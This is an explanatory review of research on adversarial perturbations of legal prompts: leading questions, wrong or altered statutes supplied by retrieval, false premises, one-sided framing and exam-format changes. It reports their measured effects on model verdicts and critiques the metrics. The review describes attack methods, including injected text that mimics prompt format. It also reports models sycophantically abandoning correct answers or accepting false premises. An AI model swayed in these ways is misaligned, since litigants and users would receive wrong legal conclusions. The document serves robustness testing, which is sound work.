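# How adversarial changes at each step of a legal argument affect the conclusions of language models

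## The steps of a legal argument and how an attack on one is scored

Large language models are programs that are trained on very large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Lawyers use them for research and drafting, and some scholars have proposed using them to assist judges or even to decide cases at first instance.

How much to trust a model's legal answer depends partly on the reasons behind it. A judge who convicts a man of theft should do so because he took something that was not his, and should reach the same verdict if the clerk misspells a street name. To test language models for the same consistency, researchers take cases with known outcomes, change one thing in each, give the model both versions and count how often its answers differ. They call such a change a perturbation, or an adversarial attack if it is designed to push the model towards a wrong answer.

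### The syllogism, IRAC and five places for an edit

Most of these tests treat a legal argument as a syllogism, which applies a rule to a set of facts. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023) traces the form to Aristotle. A standard example is "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore, Socrates is mortal." In a court, the major premise (the general statement) is the law, the minor premise (the particular statement) is the facts of the case, and the conclusion is the judgment.

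An example from Jiang and Yang shows why the parts have to connect. A kicks B to the ground and uses coercion to take B's phone, worth 840 yuan. When asked to think step by step, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, listed the kick and the taking of the phone, then concluded that A had committed theft and assault. It had the facts right but didn't apply the rule that makes force and taking together a single crime, robbery. When the prompt explained the syllogism and asked the model to use it, the model set out the law on robbery, then the facts, and concluded that A had committed robbery.

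Law schools teach a longer scheme called IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. The writer names the question the facts raise, identifies the rules that govern it, works out how they apply, and states the result. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use IRAC to sort the difficulties AI systems face in judging, but warn that real legal argument is far more complicated. They also note that IRAC has no step for the facts or the evidence behind them, and they cover both under application.

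The syllogism includes the facts but not the question, and it does not name the reasoning that joins the two premises. Comparing the schemes gives five places where an argument can be edited.

| Point of attack | In the syllogism | In IRAC | What someone might edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Outside it | Issue | The wording of what the model has to decide |
| Law | Major premise | Rule | The statute or precedent in the prompt |
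| Facts | Minor premise | No letter; part of application | The account of what happened |
| Reasoning | The link between the premises | Application | A step in the written analysis |
| Conclusion | Conclusion | Conclusion | A hint about what the answer should be |

The steps depend on each other more than a table can show. A lawyer needs some idea of the law to know which facts matter, and needs the facts to know which law to look up. The label "an attack on the law" therefore identifies only the step that was edited. The model's error may occur at a different step, since a model given the wrong statute may misread the facts to fit it.

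### A fire in a factory

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, illustrate their attacks with a case about a factory fire. A worker pours a substance in breach of the plant's safety rules, a conveyor belt ignites, and the fire destroys the facilities. Two crimes in Chinese law might apply, arson and negligently causing a serious accident, the second of which covers people whose breach of safety rules at work has serious results.

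Chinese doctrine separates such crimes by their constituent elements, the conditions that must all hold before an act amounts to a given crime. The four elements are who acted (the subject), their state of mind, their conduct, and the legally protected interest they violated. Here the subject is a factory worker, the conduct is a breach of safety rules, and the interest is public security, which arson also violates. The worker's state of mind distinguishes this case from arson, because an arsonist intends to start a fire, while the worker intended, at most, to skip a safety precaution.

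The explanation that Hu and colleagues print seems to swap the mental states of the two crimes, since it calls the worker's state of mind deliberate and describes arson as negligently causing a fire. A worker may break a safety rule on purpose, but the crime is still one of negligence if he did not intend the fire. Hu and colleagues also reject arson because it requires neither a factory worker nor a breach of safety procedures. That does not rule it out, since a factory worker can commit arson like anyone else. The two crimes differ in intent, so the right answer remains negligently causing a serious accident if an edit renames the factory, but becomes arson if an edit has the worker set fire to the belt on purpose.

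### How Hu and colleagues built their test

The test task is charge prediction, which means naming the crime that fits a description of facts. The cases come from two public collections of Chinese criminal material. LEVEN, which is used to train programs to detect events in legal documents, supplied 3,323 cases. CAIL2018, which draws on the Chinese courts' official website and is widely used for predicting judgments, supplied 15,806. The crime labels were updated to match current criminal law.

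Each question sets out the facts and then offers four crimes in random order. One is correct, and the other three are similar crimes that legal professionals readily confuse with it. Ten law graduate students annotated the cases to produce the lists of similar crimes. Legal experts also marked the four elements in the facts, compiled synonyms for legal and everyday words, and prepared sentences of background narration. This material let the researchers target legally significant words in their edits or deliberately avoid them.

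The prompt tells the model to return only the number of its choice, which makes scoring easy. But the number doesn't show how the model reached its answer, and there is no written analysis to tamper with. Acquittal isn't among the options. Random guessing would score 25%. In long cases, the facts were cut off at the end of a sentence to fit the prompt within the model's input limit, so some questions may have lost a relevant fact.

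The authors ran five models, all of 2023 or 2024:

- GPT-3.5-turbo, from OpenAI
- Baichuan2-7B-chat, a small open Chinese model
- ChatGLM3-6B, another
- LLaMA3, Meta's open model, in a version with further training in Chinese
- Farui, Alibaba's model for legal work

Before any attack, these models got between 67.1% (GPT-3.5) and 84.9% (Farui) of the LEVEN questions right. Hu and colleagues then attacked at three levels, named after the major premise, the minor premise and the conclusion. They count rewording the question as an attack on the major premise, and have no level for the reasoning between the premises and the conclusion. Many of the attacks try to mislead the model with a similar crime. In the factory fire, that might mean placing the statute on arson in the prompt, or adding that somebody thinks the worker committed arson. The effects ranged from no measurable change, when they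 swapped ordinary words for synonyms, to a loss of over two-fifths of a model's accuracy, when they added somebody's opinion.

### When the answer should stay and when it should move

Hu and colleagues intended all their edits to leave the correct answer unchanged. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls such edits label-preserving perturbations and distinguishes them from label-changing ones. A label-preserving perturbation changes only what is legally irrelevant, so if f(x) is a model's answer to case x and τ(x) is the edited case, a sound model should give f(τ(x)) = f(x). A label-changing perturbation alters something legally relevant so that the correct answer changes, and the model should give the new answer.

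A test suite needs both label-preserving edits, which should leave the answer unchanged, and edits that should change it. A program that answered "arson" to every question would pass every test of the first kind, and only the second kind would expose it. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) ran a test of the second kind in *Generative Gap Filling*. They hid a term of a real contract, reversed the direction of other terms, and found that the models' predictions of the hidden term changed with the text.

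Deciding which group an edit belongs to is a legal judgment, and it can depend on which answer the researcher scores. Chen and colleagues list "prior unrelated behavior" among the things that should not alter a decision, and recidivism among the things that should. These are consistent because a past conviction doesn't turn an accident into arson, but it may lengthen a sentence. Adding a past conviction can therefore be label-preserving for the charge and label-changing for the penalty. The number of changed answers measures errors only if the researcher has classified the edits correctly.

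### Four scores and what each leaves out

The simplest score is accuracy under attack, the share of questions that the model still gets right after the edit. To compare models that started from different levels, Hu and colleagues convert it into a performance drop ratio (PDR), the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed:

PDR = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ original accuracy)

LLaMA3 initially answered the LEVEN questions with an accuracy of 0.679. In the "judge" condition, which adds one sentence reporting an opinion in favour of a similar crime, its accuracy fell to 0.379. The PDR is the fraction of the original accuracy that was lost: 1 − 0.379/0.679 = 0.442, or 44.2%. Over 3,323 cases, the drop amounts to roughly a thousand fewer correct answers. A PDR of zero means that accuracy did not change, and a negative PDR means that it rose, as it did when the added text was the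 correct statute.

Because PDR is a ratio, it makes the same loss look worse in a weaker model. Under the same attack, Farui fell from 0.849 to 0.555. That loss of 29.4 percentage points is nearly the same as LLaMA3's 30.0, but Farui started from a higher accuracy, so its PDR is lower, at 34.6%. PDR would also stay below 100% if an attack reduced a model to random guessing. For LLaMA3, guessing among the four options would give an accuracy of 0.25 and a PDR of about 63%. A higher PDR would mean that the attack was steering the model to wrong answers more often than chance would.

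The larger problem is that PDR compares two totals, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 cases right. After an edit, 20 of those 70 answers become wrong and 10 of the 30 wrong answers become right. The model now gets 60 right, a PDR of 14.3%, but at least 30 answers changed. The other 20 wrong answers may also have changed from one wrong crime to another, which would not affect accuracy.

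| Score | Calculation for these 100 cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Performance drop ratio | 1 − 60/70 | 14.3% |
| Attack success rate | 20 of the 70 answers that were right | 28.6% |
| Invariance | 50 to 70 answers identical, of 100 | 50% to 70% |

Attack success rate is usually the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong, though some researchers count only the answers that moved to the option the attacker was pushing. Under the usual definition, PDR equals the attack success rate minus the ratio of answers that turned from wrong to right to answers that were originally right. In the example, this is 28.6% minus 14.3%. The two measures are equal only if no wrong answer turns right.

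Invariance is the share of cases in which the answer is the same before and after the edit, whether or not it is correct. Chen and colleagues define it as the average, over pairs of a case and an edit, of a quantity that is 1 when f(x) = f(τ(x)) and 0 otherwise. Some papers report its complement, the flip rate. Unlike the other scores, invariance needs no answer key, which is an advantage in law because the key is often disputed. After critics objected that legal meaning offers no accessible ground truth, Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause that the parties had signed in order to have an answer key. The weakness of invariance, as noted earlier, is that the program that always outputs "arson" scores 100%.

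For LEVEN, Hu and colleagues report accuracies and PDRs, but the number of changed answers can't be calculated from those. LLaMA3's accuracy fell by 30 points, so at least 30% of its answers must have changed. Much less can be inferred where accuracy barely moved. GPT-3.5 scored 0.671 both before and after ordinary words were replaced with synonyms, yet anywhere from none to about 66% of its answers could have changed. The low end is far more plausible, but the PDR of 0.00% doesn't establish it. The number of changed answers matters because a defendant whose case is now decided wrongly isn't helped by a correction in someone else's.

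### Asking the same question twice

All of these scores count any change in a model's output after an edit as an effect of the edit. This is valid only if the output would have stayed the same without the edit, but language models sometimes give different outputs for the same input.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often language models change their answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They used 500 decisions of the United States federal courts of appeals in which one judge dissented, so each case was hard enough to divide professionals. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed to make the case harder to recognise. They then asked each model 20 times, in identical words, which party should win each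 case. They set the temperature to zero, at which a model should always choose the likeliest next word. They counted a question as unstable if even one of the 20 answers favoured a different party from the rest.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%, all in versions from late 2024. o1 was also tested on 50 of the questions and was unstable on 14 of them (28%), but OpenAI fixes that model's temperature at 1, so some variation is expected. The three main models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, though that is about twice as many as expected by chance.

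The cause is uncertain, because the companies do not disclose how they run the models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that computers get slightly different sums when they add long lists of decimals in a different order, and that successive requests may go to different machines. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to each interest, much as the judges in the original case had differed.

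These percentages are easy to misuse as a baseline. An attack study usually runs each case once before the edit and once after, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme ran every question 20 times, which gave the answer more chances to change. If a question splits 19 to 1, two of its runs picked at random disagree only 10% of the time. If it splits 10 to 10, they disagree 53% of the time. GPT-4o's 43.0% of unstable questions therefore means that between 4% and 23% of its answers would change from one run to the next. The lower part of that range is more likely, since a disproportionate number of GPT-4o's questions fell just short of full agreement. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the equivalent range is 1% to 6%. If an attack on questions like these flipped 5% of GPT-4o's answers, run-to-run variation alone might account for the changes.

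Split appeals are also among the hardest legal questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that the task requires a model to account fully for every issue in a case, whereas many legal tests involve one narrow question. Answers should vary less when a model picks a crime from a list of four, but variation is not limited to close calls. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of how errors in answers to legal queries differ by place, used the same three models at temperature zero. Answers varied enough in early testing that the study sampled every query ten times and kept the most common response.

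The nearest figures for newer models come from outside law. In a pilot with 50 items, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two chatbots' answers ten times at temperature zero. The verdict was not the same in all ten runs for 20% of the items, but two runs disagreed on an average of 6.4% of items, so the two ways of counting can give very different results. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) put 16 questions about two biomedical papers to GPT-5, 30 times each, and 443 of the 480 responses (92.3%) were stable. These newer models look steadier than GPT-4o did, but the tasks are too different for a proper comparison, and both models still showed some variation.

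Small models can give different answers when asked the same question again, and most of the models in Hu and colleagues' test are small. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At low temperatures, the models typically answered only 50% to 80% of the questions consistently. Two of the models in Hu and colleagues' test, Baichuan2-7B and ChatGLM3-6B, are in that size range. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs of the unedited questions, so the share of changed answers that would have changed without the edits is unknown.

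Random flips between runs do little to undermine Hu and colleagues' large results, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel out in the total. In the Gemini pilot, the overall winner was the same in all ten runs. On a legal classification task, *LAMUS* (2026) ran LLaMA-3-8B ten times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.56 percentage points. If Hu and colleagues' LLaMA3 varied as much, two runs of the unedited test could easily differ by a PDR of 2%. A PDR of 44% is far too large to be explained by such variation. But Hu and colleagues also treat any PDR above zero as a sign that an attack had an effect, and the many values under 2% are too small to support that conclusion.

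A sound test would ask the unedited question several times and report how often the answer changes. These repeated runs are needed even at temperature zero, where GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all changed some of their answers. The test would then make a harmless edit of about the same length and in the same place as the attack, because a model may react to any added sentence, whatever its content. The effect of the attack is the change that remains after subtracting the changes found in the repeated runs and those caused by the harmless edit. One of the attacks used by Hu and colleagues is close to such a harmless edit. It adds the sentence "It was a fine day" to the end of the facts, and it shifted no model's accuracy on LEVEN by as much as 2% of its starting value.

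### Accident, slant and design

Many of the changes used in these tests could also happen by accident. Hu and colleagues say they modelled their attacks on mistakes that legal experts might make in practice, such as typing errors, using a near-synonym for a legal term, or retrieving the wrong statute. For accidents, the relevant measure is the average effect of the mistakes people really make, which can be small with recent models. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typing errors and other surface noise to non-legal texts that models had to judge. GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its decisions, while the least steady model in the study, a version of Llama, changed 10.7% when the noise consisted of typos. Some of GPT-5.4's 2% may be variation that occurs even when the question is identical, because the model runs on its maker's servers.

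People with a stake in the answer make another kind of edit, usually without thinking of it as one. A tenant describes the landlord's conduct from the tenant's point of view, and a paid advocate does the same for a client. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much the advocate's skill matters. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and 20 model configurations decided between them. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so equally skilled advocates should each have won half the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges, and up to 90% of the time with some open models. Part of this effect is appropriate, because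 argument should be able to change the result, but it is hard to tell a better legal point from a better-written one.

A user with a stake in the outcome can exploit instability even more easily, by asking the same question again. If a model favours the other side in 70% of runs, a user who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one favourable answer, and can show that one to a client or an opponent without having changed a word of the question.

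A deliberate adversary chooses an edit for its effect. Chen and colleagues include such edits in their scheme, such as instructions that demand a particular verdict and text that imitates the format of a prompt so that the model treats it as a command. The average is the wrong statistic for these edits because an adversary can try many wordings and submit the one that works. If each of ten wordings independently had a one-in-twenty chance of tipping a case, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%. Hu and colleagues inserted the same form of words into every case, with a similar crime filled in, and did not search for the most effective wording. Their edit is more targeted than most accidental changes but much weaker than what a patient adversary could find.

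## Changes to the question

The wording of a question can change while the law and the facts stay the same. "Was this arson?" and "Which crime was this?" should lead to the same verdict on the factory fire, whoever is asking. Researchers have tested language models with questions that hint at an answer, contain a mistake or are slanted towards one side, and with exam questions in unusual formats.

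### Naming a crime in the question

In their test, Hu and colleagues normally prompt the model to determine which of four crimes the defendant may be guilty of. In their similar-crime attack, they instead ask whether the defendant commits a named similar crime "or other crime". For the factory fire, the question would be whether the worker commits arson or some other crime. The facts and the four options stay the same, and so does the right answer, because the new question contains no claim about what the worker did or intended.

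All five models, which date from 2023 and 2024, lost accuracy on the LEVEN cases:

| Model | Accuracy, normal question | Accuracy, leading question | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 84.9% | 75.8% | 10.7% |
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 65.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 51.9% | 22.7% |
| LLaMA3 | 67.9% | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 53.6% | 27.0% |

ChatGLM3's loss, the largest, amounts to about 660 correct answers.

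Hu and colleagues classify this attack under the major premise because a judge has to find the applicable law before applying it, and a mention of arson may lead the model to the wrong law. That is a theory about where the error occurs, but the edit itself changes the issue. It supplies no law and turns an open choice among four crimes into a choice between one named crime and everything else. The classification affects the remedy. Adding the correct statute should help if the model is recalling the wrong law, but a neutral question is the better remedy if the model is treating the wording as a hint.

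The accuracy figures don't show which of these happened, because they don't show in how many of the new errors the model chose the named crime. Some models may have chosen a different wrong crime, or replied "other crime", which matches none of the four options. A useful control would name the correct crime in half the questions. A model that chooses whichever crime is named would then do better on that half and worse on the other.

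It is fair to count these changed answers as errors, because the facts in the prompt were enough for the models to get most of these cases right under the normal question. Whether a worker is found to have committed arson should not depend on whether the prosecutor mentioned arson first. The wording might also sway a human reader, since people who ask whether something was arson usually have a reason to suspect it.

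### Questions built on a mistake

A false-premise question is based on an untrue assumption. An example is asking in which year the Supreme Court overruled a case that still stands. The correct answer is that the Court has not overruled the case, so any year is wrong.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, put two questions with false premises to 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. One asked about a judge's dissenting opinion in an appeal where that judge had not dissented. The other asked for the year the United States Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. A model passed if it did not supply the information and failed if it answered as though the premise were true. The models often failed, and they failed more often on the overruling question than on the dissent question. They also did worse on cases from lower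 courts.

Unlike the other three models, Llama 2 almost always rejected the false premise, but often by claiming that the case or the judge did not exist, when both were real. Dahl and colleagues counted these replies as passes. On ordinary questions about real cases, Llama 2 had the highest error rate of the four models, at 88%. A false-premise test can therefore mislead unless it includes matching questions with true premises.

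*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) included that control. The study covers the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, with every question in both Arabic and English. One false-premise question is whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs the duty to notify the regulator of a data breach. Article 20 is about data portability, the right to take one's data to another service. The matching questions pair an article with its real subject. In July 2026, Alrajeh put the questions to three models that were free to use: Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. All three could reply that they were unsure.

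When a question cited the wrong article, the models accepted it in 19.2% of 52 responses, correctly rejected it in 63.5%, and did neither in the rest. On questions with true premises, they were right 57.7% of the time. A general habit of agreeing with the user doesn't explain these results, because models with that habit would have accepted nearly all the premises, true or false. Alrajeh scores every acceptance of a false premise as sycophancy, but some may be ignorance, since a model that doesn't know what an article covers may guess "yes". A test could separate the two by first asking which article governs the subject, then checking whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests another article.

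The sample is also small. Ten acceptances out of 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 32%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the same questions recur across models and languages. Limits on free use cut the whole study to 372 of its 720 planned responses.

The same study also includes a less obvious false premise, in questions that ask which article of a law sets a deadline when none does. Saudi law leaves some deadlines, such as the 72 hours for reporting a data breach, to separate implementing regulations, so the correct reply is that no article of the law sets them. The models still cited an article in 6 of 9 responses to questions of this type. Across all the unanswerable questions about the Saudi law, they made up an answer 48.4% of the time, while they accepted the wrong article numbers 19.2% of the time. The two groups of questions differ in content as well as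 form, but the gap may arise because a yes-or-no question offers "no" as a reply, while a "which article" question doesn't offer a way to reject its premise.

The choice of law mattered much more than the choice of language. The models made up answers to 30.0% of unanswerable questions in English and 31.0% in Arabic. They correctly declined to cite an article for 89.3% of unanswerable questions about the GDPR, but only 50.0% of those about the Saudi law. A false premise is easier to reject when the model has learned what the law actually says, and all three models had learned the GDPR well. When asked directly which article governs a subject, they were right at least 94% of the time for the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law.

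### Questions that take a side

People rarely ask legal questions from a neutral position; they want to know whether they can keep the deposit, or whether their neighbour is right about the fence. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) compared direct factual questions with requests to judge what a speaker in a conversation had said. In the paper's example, a model answers the factual question correctly, but gives the opposite and unsafe answer when the same misconception appears in a dialogue. The questions were not specifically legal, but clients often ask legal questions this way, repeating what somebody told them and asking if it is true.

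*AFL-Law* (2026) tested slanted wording on 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India, measuring how often framing that favoured one side changed the verdict a model had given as a neutral judge. The verdict changed 71% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, or 76% when the model was set to reason for longer, and 100% of the time for xAI's Grok 4-20-R. Translating the cases into Hindi, Chinese or Spanish changed fewer verdicts.

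Run-to-run variation can't explain rates this high. But the difference between 71% and 76% is only five cases in 100 and could easily be chance, so it is little evidence that longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 more suggestible. There is also no sign that longer reasoning helped.

A changed verdict was an error if the framing only described the same events in more sympathetic words. If the framing added a legal argument that was not in the neutral version, the change could be a proper response, particularly as nobody argued the other side. The judges in Suttle and Lillis' simulated appeals heard an advocate for each party, a safeguard that is missing when only one party writes the question.

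Users can also pressure a model after its first answer. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* (2026) examined what happens when a user keeps challenging a model's legal answer without offering any legal support. One legal model ranked second-safest on a standard test of resistance to people claiming professional authority, but it kept its answer on fewer than 7% of items under a series of challenges. It gave up most of its correct answers after ordinary disagreement, before anyone had claimed to be a lawyer. A test that changes the question once and records one reply would miss this weakness.

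### Changing the format of an exam question

Much of the evidence that language models know any law comes from multiple-choice exams, where a model may score well by exploiting the format. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, checked for this with questions from MMLU, a widely used public collection. They matched three legal subjects (professional law, jurisprudence and international law) with three medical ones (professional medicine, anatomy and clinical knowledge), and altered the questions in six ways:

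- Roman numerals replace the letters that label the options.
- The options have no labels at all.
- The correct option always comes last.
- The model has to pick out all the incorrect options instead of the correct one.
- The sentence "None of the provided options is correct" replaces the correct option, and so becomes the right answer.
- The model sees the options without the question.

The first four changes had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, both released in 2025. Averaged over three subjects, neither model's score moved more than 6.4 percentage points from normal in either field. Scores on some single subjects changed more. For example, GPT-OSS lost 10.8 points on international law in one of these tests. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so changes of a point or two are not meaningful.

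The last two changes had large effects:

| Average accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash, law | Gemini 2.5 Flash, medicine | GPT-OSS 120B, law | GPT-OSS 120B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal question | 87.3% | 91.7% | 77.6% | 90.1% |
| Correct option removed | 51.8% | 62.7% | 46.4% | 70.7% |
| Options without the question | 65.4% | 52.2% | 59.8% | 48.3% |

When the correct option was missing, the models often chose a wrong one. This could happen even if they reasoned well about the law. Exams almost always include the right answer, and candidates learn to pick the best option even if none looks perfect. Bar exam options also tend to pair a result with a reason, so removing the official answer may leave another that a lawyer could defend. The same problem appeared in medicine. Gemini lost 35.5 points in law and 29.0 in medicine, and GPT-OSS lost 31.2 and 19.4. The losses were larger in law,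 but most of the problem isn't specific to law. It is still a serious fault in a legal adviser, who must sometimes tell a client that none of the proposed courses of action is lawful.

With the question removed, Gemini still scored 65.4% in law, where guessing among four options would score 25%. An answer ought to depend on the question, so accuracy should fall when the question is removed, and it fell much more in medicine than in law. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns in the options of legal exams instead of understanding the law.

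The scores may have other explanations. Some options may state a rule of law that is true or false whatever the question, and a model needs legal knowledge to spot the true one. The models may also have seen these exams during training, since MMLU has been public for years. Removing the questions lowered Gemini's score from 90.1% to 84.3% in international law, and from 82.1% to 54.6% in professional law, where questions tend to set out the facts of a dispute. One would expect this difference if many international law options can be judged on their own.

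Molfetta and colleagues also stress that the models did better without the question than without the correct option in law, but worse in medicine. Both models' averages show this contrast, but some individual subjects show the opposite. In jurisprudence, Gemini scored 57.4% without the question and 59.3% without the correct option. In clinical knowledge, it scored 57.5% without the question and 54.9% without the correct option.

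Molfetta and colleagues define an Artifact Exploitation Index (AEI) to summarise how much a model depends on the answer options. The index uses INC, the model's accuracy when it has to select the incorrect options, and NP, its accuracy when none of the original options is correct. Each is an average over tests with no reference text, tests with a genuine one and tests with a misleadingly altered one.

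AEI = max(0, INC − NP) ÷ (1 − NP)

A model with an INC of 0.85 and an NP of 0.50 has an AEI of 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. Molfetta and colleagues take a high value as a sign that the model matches patterns in the options instead of checking whether an answer is valid. But a model with perfect knowledge of the law would also get the highest possible AEI, with an INC of 1 and an NP of 0, if it always treated one of the original options as right. A model that failed both tests equally would have an AEI of zero. The index therefore mainly measures how strongly a model tends to treat one of the original options as right.

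The researchers could test whether that expectation is only an exam habit by warning in the prompt that the correct answer may be missing, and removing it from some questions but not others. If accuracy recovered, the model had been following exam conventions. Otherwise, the model could not distinguish a wrong legal answer from a right one unless the right one was also among the options.

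## Changes to the law and citations supplied

Many legal tools supplement what a model learned in training with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. The search may return the wrong statute or judgment, an old version of the right one, or nothing that settles the question. Researchers imitate these failures by changing the law in the prompt while keeping the facts the same.

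### The statute for the wrong crime

Hu and colleagues tried this on the LEVEN cases with their five models from 2023 and 2024. After the four options, they inserted the statute for a similar crime and told the model it could refer to it. For the factory fire, that might be the statute on arson. In a separate condition, they inserted the statute for the correct crime.

| Model | No statute | Correct statute | Wrong statute | PDR, wrong statute |
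|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 84.9% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 2.9% |
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 84.0% | 72.8% | 6.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 79.8% | 62.5% | 6.9% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 83.4% | 65.2% | 11.2% |
| LLaMA3 | 67.9% | 83.4% | 47.1% | 30.6% |

Every model gave more correct answers when supplied with the correct statute and fewer when supplied with the wrong one. With the wrong statute, LLaMA3 gave about 690 fewer correct answers, while Farui's drop was not much larger than the difference that might occur between two identical runs.

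Hu and colleagues argue that a judge would compare the facts with the statute, see that they don't match, and find the right statute. That standard is fair here because the arson statute, though real and in force, doesn't cover a worker's carelessness, so the correct answer is unchanged.

The totals give some idea of whether the models made that comparison. If a model blindly picked the crime described in the statute in a fixed share of cases and otherwise answered as before, the share of wrong answers corrected by the right statute would equal the share of right answers made wrong by the wrong statute. For GPT-3.5, the right statute corrected a net 39% of the wrong answers, while the wrong statute made a net 7% of the right answers wrong. For LLaMA3, the figures are 48% and 31%. These numbers don't fit blind copying. The models may have checked the statute against the facts, or they may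 have been less sure of their wrong answers and so more likely to change them.

Oddly, giving models the full statute for the similar crime usually reduced their accuracy less than only naming the crime. GPT-3.5 lost 22.7% of its accuracy when Hu and colleagues only mentioned the crime in the question, but 6.9% when they supplied the statute. Three of the other models show the same pattern, and only LLaMA3 lost more from the statute. Perhaps a statute gives a model conditions to test against the facts that a name alone doesn't. A control with an irrelevant statute, such as one on tax evasion, would show how much of LLaMA3's loss came from having any legal text after the options.

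### Altered European Union law

The law inserted in that test was genuine, but Molfetta and colleagues altered the law itself in LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of questions that accompanies their exam-format tests. The set draws on EUR-Lex, the official portal of European Union law, which records how one act affects another. An act may repeal an earlier one expressly or by implication, make it obsolete, correct it, complete it, extend its validity or extend its application. The set has 161 multiple-choice questions for each of these seven relations, 1,127 in all, written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 880 pairs of acts dated between 1953 and 2025.

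Every model answered the questions without any legal text, then with the two true acts, then with altered versions of them. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the alterations, and was given the question, the options and the right answer to do so. It was instructed to mislead without stating a wrong answer outright. It could shift dates, change whom or what a rule covers, change which rule takes priority, or add side information that encourages a misreading.

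One question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had taken over the saithe quotas, while an older one still covered herring, so the right answer names a different regulation for each fish. The altered version adds "uniform" to the new regulation's title, adds a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages completed after publication, makes it replace "all temporary arrangements", and moves the herring provisions to a less obvious place. A reader could easily conclude that the new regulation covers both fish.

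Guessing would score 25%. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | No text | True texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

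The true texts helped a great deal, and Gemini made almost no mistakes with them. The altered texts pushed six of the seven models below the guessing rate. If these texts had only confused the models, the scores would be near the guessing rate, so the texts must have led the models to particular wrong answers. Gemini scored 56.5 points lower with the altered texts than with no text, so it answered at least 56.5% of the questions correctly without a text and then wrongly with an altered one.

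The difficulty of implied repeal seems to come more from Llama 3.1 than from the legal relation itself. Molfetta and colleagues single out implied repeal as hard even when models have the true texts, citing Llama's score of 62.1% on those questions. But Llama also scored 62.1% on express repeal, and Gemini scored 98.8% on implied repeal.

Molfetta and colleagues also varied how much of the text they altered. They divided the texts into chunks, altered between 20% and 100% of them, and ran GPT-OSS 20B three times at each level. Its accuracy on the legal questions was 88.4% with true texts, 35.7% with a fifth of the text altered, and 14.8% with all of it altered. Altering the first fifth therefore lowered accuracy by about 53 points, and altering the other four-fifths lowered it by about 21. Even at 20%, the model did worse than it did with no text at all (53.9%). A single date can decide a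 legal question, so a model can be less accurate with a mostly accurate set of documents than with no documents.

### Whether following the altered text was a mistake

Some of these alterations change the correct answer for a reader who has only the supplied text. One act required the European Commission to inform the Council once an amount reached 2,800 million ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro). The altered version raises the threshold to 2,900 million. Under that version, the correct option is that no notice is needed, but the answer key marks it wrong.

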